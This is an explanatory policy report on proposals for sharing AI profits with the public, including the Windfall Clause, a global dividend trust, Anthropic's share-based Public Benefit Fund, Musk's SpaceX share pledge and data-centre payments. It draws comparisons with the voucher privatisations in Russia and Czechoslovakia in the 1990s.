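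*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports another Verasight survey, which asked 1,000 adults which of seven AI policies they would request from politicians. A dividend funded by taxes on AI companies and data centres came first, with 39.9%, and only 8.7% wanted politicians to do nothing. About 60% didn't choose the dividend, even though people could choose as many policies as they liked. The two surveys asked about different policies, but the lower support for the dividend in this one may be a better guide to how many people would push for such a policy.

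Support could also fall once people worked out what the levy would do to their savings. Eight large technology companies make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, the share index that many Americans' retirement savings follow. If all of their business counted as AI, someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index would lose about $20,000, or about 19 years of payments at $1,029 a year. The real loss would be smaller because the levy would cover only their AI operations. People with no shares, whom the dividend would help most, would lose nothing this way.

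## Shares and money promised by AI companies

A company can promise part of its wealth to the public without waiting for Congress to pass a levy like Sanders's. Anthropic and Elon Musk both promised shares in October 2026. Under an older proposal, AI companies would sign contracts to give away part of their future profits.

### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies commit to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits from AI. Companies would sign before anyone knows which of them, if any, will earn such profits, so the expected cost to each is small. For example, a company that saw a 1% chance of owing $371 billion would have an expected cost of $3.7 billion. Signing might also earn it goodwill from staff and governments.

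The threshold is a share of world output, so it rises as the economy grows. Suppose a company promised 1% of any profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of any profit above that. If the world produced $120 trillion a year and the company earned $3 trillion, it would owe:

| Part of the profit | Amount | Rate | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion | $120 billion | 0% | Nothing |
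| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| Above $1.2 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |
| Total | $3 trillion | | $370.8 billion |

A company with a profit of $3 trillion would owe about 12% of it, or $45 for each person on Earth. No company has earned close to that much. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*, written in late 2024, gives 1% of world output as an example of a trigger and says that the most profitable company was several hundred billion dollars short of it. At the rates above, a company with a profit of $200 billion would owe $800 million, or ten cents per person. The clause insures against an extreme outcome, and workers who lost their jobs before any company earned such profits would get almost nothing from it.

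The payment would also be very volatile. If the company's profit fell by 60%, to $1.2 trillion, its payment would fall by 97%, to $10.8 billion.

Yelizarova doubts that the original clause would work, because companies can move profits out of reach and can manipulate the threshold or delay crossing it. For example, if the company in the table split in half, each half would owe $70.8 billion, for a total of $142 billion, less than two-fifths of what the single company would owe. A contract could count related companies together, as Sanders's bill does, but it couldn't bind a rival that had never signed, and investors might then prefer that rival.

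Enforcement is another difficulty. Somebody needs the right to sue if the company doesn't pay, and the obvious candidate is the charity that would receive the money. But the charity would be suing one of the richest companies in history while depending on it for future income, so it might well accept a smaller payment. Yelizarova thinks a new version would need tighter definitions, stronger enforcement and outside pressure.

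### A dividend for the whole world

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, started designing the Windfall Trust to hold and pay out money of this kind. By late 2024 it was turning the project into a separate organisation. The trust's fund would belong to all of humanity, and everyone born on Earth would be entitled to a share. It would pay the most economically vulnerable people first and aim eventually to guarantee everyone a minimum income.

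The Sanders, Byrne and OpenAI proposals would each pay people in one country. The global dividend is the main proposal that would reach people in countries with no large AI companies to tax. Yelizarova argues that these countries could be hit hardest, because companies may bring production home if machines become cheaper than the lowest-paid workers. She cites a PwC estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, of which only $1.7 trillion would go to Global South countries other than China, which together have most of the world's people.

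She suggests several sources of money besides company pledges and shares. AI providers could require large employers that automate much of their workforce to pay into a global fund to keep their access to advanced AI. But any provider that didn't charge would win customers from those that did. Governments could tax AI profits and send part of the revenue abroad, though rich countries now give only about 0.3% of their national income in foreign aid. She also proposes giving AI companies the copyright exemptions they want in exchange for an income for the public. An advantage of this trade is that governments control something the companies need.

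Giving the world's poorest 800 million people even $0.75 a day, the amount GiveDirectly pays in Kenya, would cost about $219 billion a year. A fund that pays out 4% a year would need $5.5 trillion to cover this. If the trust received the $371 billion from the example and saved it, it could pay each person about $19 a year under the same rule, but saving the money would protect recipients from swings in company profits.

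Yelizarova doesn't expect governments to agree to this soon. She points out that countries built their welfare systems in response to the upheaval of industrialisation, and that 44 countries founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF) after a depression and during a world war. She wants a plan to be ready for the next crisis. However, the IMF is very different from a fund that gives each person a right to a payment. It lends to governments, and the countries that contribute most have the most votes. No existing court could enforce an individual's right to a payment against a global fund.

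### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic's board may contribute another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The fund could make large donations to charities or "direct distributions to specific populations". Anthropic gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of a problem the fund could address, and says the $200 million it has already committed to that problem may not be enough.

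Before Anthropic listed on the stock market, *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) valued the 5% at $48 billion. If the fund spent 5% of that each year, it could again give each American only about $7, or it could give 120,000 people $20,000 each. Payments to a limited group, such as workers who had lost their jobs to AI, would therefore do far more good than a dividend for everyone. But the fund would have to decide who had lost a job because of AI, which is much harder than checking that a claimant is a real person.

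The additional shares could matter more than the first 5%, although the board could decide to add none. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and Anthropic's value rises to $4 trillion. If each step is 50% of the baseline, the value will have risen by six steps, and the fund could hold 17% of the shares, worth $680 billion. If each step is instead 50% above the previous one, the value will have risen by only three steps, and the fund could hold 11%, worth $440 billion.

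#### Who controls it

The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says it chose this form over a charitable foundation so that it can switch between different kinds of giving. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, told Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that the LLC doesn't have to give anything away, and that Anthropic could take all the money back. But US law requires private foundations to give away about 5% of their assets a year. Dean's is the most serious criticism of the plan. A company that holds its own shares through a subsidiary still controls them, so Anthropic will have given the public nothing until the LLC donates the shares or sells them and gives away the money.

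Anthropic does have an unusual check on its management, a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and generally elect a majority of its directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its stock-market filing of 17 November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts that majority at four of seven. Investors therefore won't choose most of the board that decides on the extra 2%.

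Anthropic's seven founders also have a good deal of power. Through a company of their own, they hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, enough to choose the other three directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trustees choose their own successors, and nobody who might receive money from the fund has a vote.

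As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its owners' profits against its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It is incorporated in Delaware, where only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue over that balance, so a laid-off worker who hoped for a payment could not.

The plan needed stockholders' approval and had not received it by 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic had also not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Anthropic (2026) announced that the listing closed on 20 November at $83 a share. In any general vote held after that, the founders could approve the fund without anyone else's support.

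Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, describes the pledge as an attempt to head off a public backlash against AI before the listing. That may be part of the motive. It doesn't make the shares less valuable to recipients, but it is a reason to ask what will hold the company to its promise after the listing. Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to public benefit when earlier pledges are included, so most of that total doesn't depend on the new fund.

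### One SpaceX share for every child

Later the same day Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, promised to give one share of his rocket company SpaceX "to every kid in America" in 2027, as The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports. A share was worth about $150 at the time, so the gift would total roughly $10 billion. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, told Marketplace that Musk could save about $7 billion in tax if he gave the shares through a charity. The government would in effect bear most of the cost. She expects the gift to benefit Musk and SpaceX more than the children.

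In 2025, Congress created Trump Accounts, which can receive gifts for children on this scale. Any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have one, and the government deposits $1,000 for citizens born from 2025 to 2028. Nobody can take money out before the year the child turns 18. From then on, the owner pays income tax when withdrawing gifts and growth, and usually a 10% penalty before age 59½, with exceptions for costs such as college and a first home.

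Michael and Susan Dell have committed $6.25 billion to the accounts of 25 million children, according to *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (Nusca, 2025). That is $250 per child, which is more than the price of one SpaceX share.

Musk's gift fits the accounts less well than the Dells' does. Under the 2025 law, a child's account can hold only low-cost funds that track an index of mainly American companies, so it could not hold a SpaceX share. Unless Congress changed the rule, Musk would have to give cash or sell the shares first. An index fund would be safer for the child than a single company's stock, but the gift would no longer be a stake in SpaceX.

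At a return of 6% a year, $150 given to a newborn would grow to about $430 by age 18. A child who received the gift at 17 would get little more than $150. The gift wouldn't help a parent who lost a job to AI, since the family couldn't withdraw the money, and adults without children would get nothing. An adult normally has to open the account, so some children would miss out because nobody had filled in a form. The accounts are tied to Social Security numbers, which is a fairly strong check against false claims.

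### Payments to people near data centres

President Trump has called for companies that build data centres to pay the people who live nearby. If a company paid $1,000 a year to each of 50,000 residents, it would spend $50 million, a small sum for a project that can cost billions. Residents also have bargaining power, because local governments can often refuse planning permission. The company would be paying for something it needs, as with Byrne's grid connections.

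A call by the president doesn't oblige any company to pay. Residents would be better protected if the town wrote the payment into its agreement with the company before construction began, since the company would have much less reason to offer it afterwards. The money would still go to places where companies build data centres rather than places where people lose their jobs. A laid-off call-centre worker in a city with no data centre would receive nothing, while a rural landowner with a secure income might be paid every year.

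### Vouchers in Russia and Czechoslovakia

The largest attempts to give company shares to the public took place in eastern Europe in the early 1990s. In October 1992 Russia began issuing each citizen, including children, a privatisation voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, then about $30. People could exchange it for shares in their employer, use it to bid for shares in other companies at auction, hand it to an investment fund or sell it. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, said a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars.

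Prices in Russia rose about 26-fold in 1992, and many families needed cash more than a share in a factory. Over the next two years, some people sold their vouchers for roughly $5 to $20. Others gave theirs to investment funds, some of which collapsed or disappeared.

In most companies, the main winners were insiders rather than the buyers of these vouchers. Under the most popular option, managers and workers could together buy 51% of their own company cheaply, and by 1994 insiders held around two-thirds of the shares in a typical privatised firm. Managers often controlled their workers' votes and bought up their shares.

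Many of the most famous oligarch fortunes came from a different scheme. In 1995, after the vouchers had expired, banks lent the government money in return for temporary control of stakes in companies such as the oil producer Yukos. The government didn't repay the loans, and the banks or their allies acquired the stakes cheaply in auctions that the banks often organised. Yelizarova's account, which traces the oligarchs to the cheap sale of vouchers, is therefore incomplete at best.

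Scholars still disagree about the rest. The economists Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who advised the Russian government, argued that reformers had to favour insiders because managers and workers could otherwise have blocked privatisation. Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova, who had worked on Russian company law, put more of the blame on privatising before courts and regulators could stop managers from looting their companies. The political scientist Daniel Treisman thinks critics have exaggerated the importance of the 1995 auctions, partly because several stakes went to managers who already ran the companies.

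Czechoslovakia started earlier and in a calmer economy. In 1992 about 8.5 million people paid 1,035 crowns, about a week's average wage, for a book of points that they could exchange for shares. Few had to sell immediately to buy food. But most didn't know which companies to choose, and a businessman named Viktor Kožený advertised that his funds would pay people ten times their money. Investment funds collected more than 70% of the points.

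Some fund managers and controlling shareholders then moved assets out of the companies into their own businesses, a practice Czechs called tunnelling. Kožený left for the Bahamas, and a Czech court later convicted him of fraud in his absence. Czechoslovakia did do better than Russia, as Yelizarova says, but public education didn't protect people who had trusted the wrong fund.

### Would the same thing happen now?

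Russians had almost no way of knowing what a share in a factory was worth. Anyone given a share in a listed company can look up its price and sell it for close to that amount, so a broker couldn't easily buy it for a fraction of its value. A recipient who sold early would give up later gains, as many recipients of airdropped tokens do, but would still get a fair price on the day of the sale.

The Trump Accounts go further by preventing sales during childhood. They also limit fund fees to 0.1% a year and require the money to be invested in funds that track an index, which would rule out a fund like Kožený's. These protections largely end at adulthood. An 18-year-old who needs rent money can sell despite the penalty, and poor recipients would presumably sell sooner than rich ones. Letting recipients sell only to the government, as Mongolia did, would tempt politicians to buy back shares just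 before elections.

None of these rules gives small shareholders any control. Even if Anthropic distributed its whole 5% to the public, the founders would keep their 50.1% of general votes and the trust would still elect most of the board. Outsiders couldn't take over the company by buying people's shares, as they might have in Russia. But the public would get only a financial interest, without the real say over how Anthropic develops AI that Sanders wants it to have.

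Existing rules also don't protect people if a company announces a gift of shares and then doesn't make it. American courts don't generally enforce a simple promise to make a gift.

### Who can change the terms

| Promise | Who sets the amount | Who could reduce or cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A formula in the contract | The company and the charity, if both agree |
| Global dividend | Not decided | Not decided |
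| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's board | Anthropic |
| SpaceX share | Musk | Musk, until he hands over the shares |
| Data-centre payment | The company, or its agreement with a town | The company, unless it has signed an agreement |

A gift is hardest to undo once it has reached its recipients. Musk couldn't take back money that was already in a child's account, and even Congress would find it awkward to do so. But a single gift provides no continuing income. Anthropic's fund could pay people for decades, so it leaves far more to the decisions of whoever controls the company at the time.

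The money at 1MDB was stolen, but Anthropic's directors could divert the fund from the public legally. They could give the money to charities that improved the company's reputation, pay people in places where it wanted to build data centres, or leave the shares where they were.

The value of the gift would also depend on a single company's share price. If Anthropic's shares fell by 60%, the fund would shrink from $48 billion to $19 billion, perhaps just as the company was trying to save money. The fund could diversify by selling shares, as Norway did, but the directors who approved the sales would answer to Anthropic's other shareholders, who might fear that the sales would lower the share price.

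A company that wanted to bind itself could transfer the shares permanently to an independent trust, with a written payout rule, a defined group of recipients and a right for those recipients to sue. Tribal law gives members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians similar protection for their payments. If Anthropic did this, it would lose the flexibility it wanted from an LLC, though it could keep some by letting the trustees choose between cash payments and other help for the same people.
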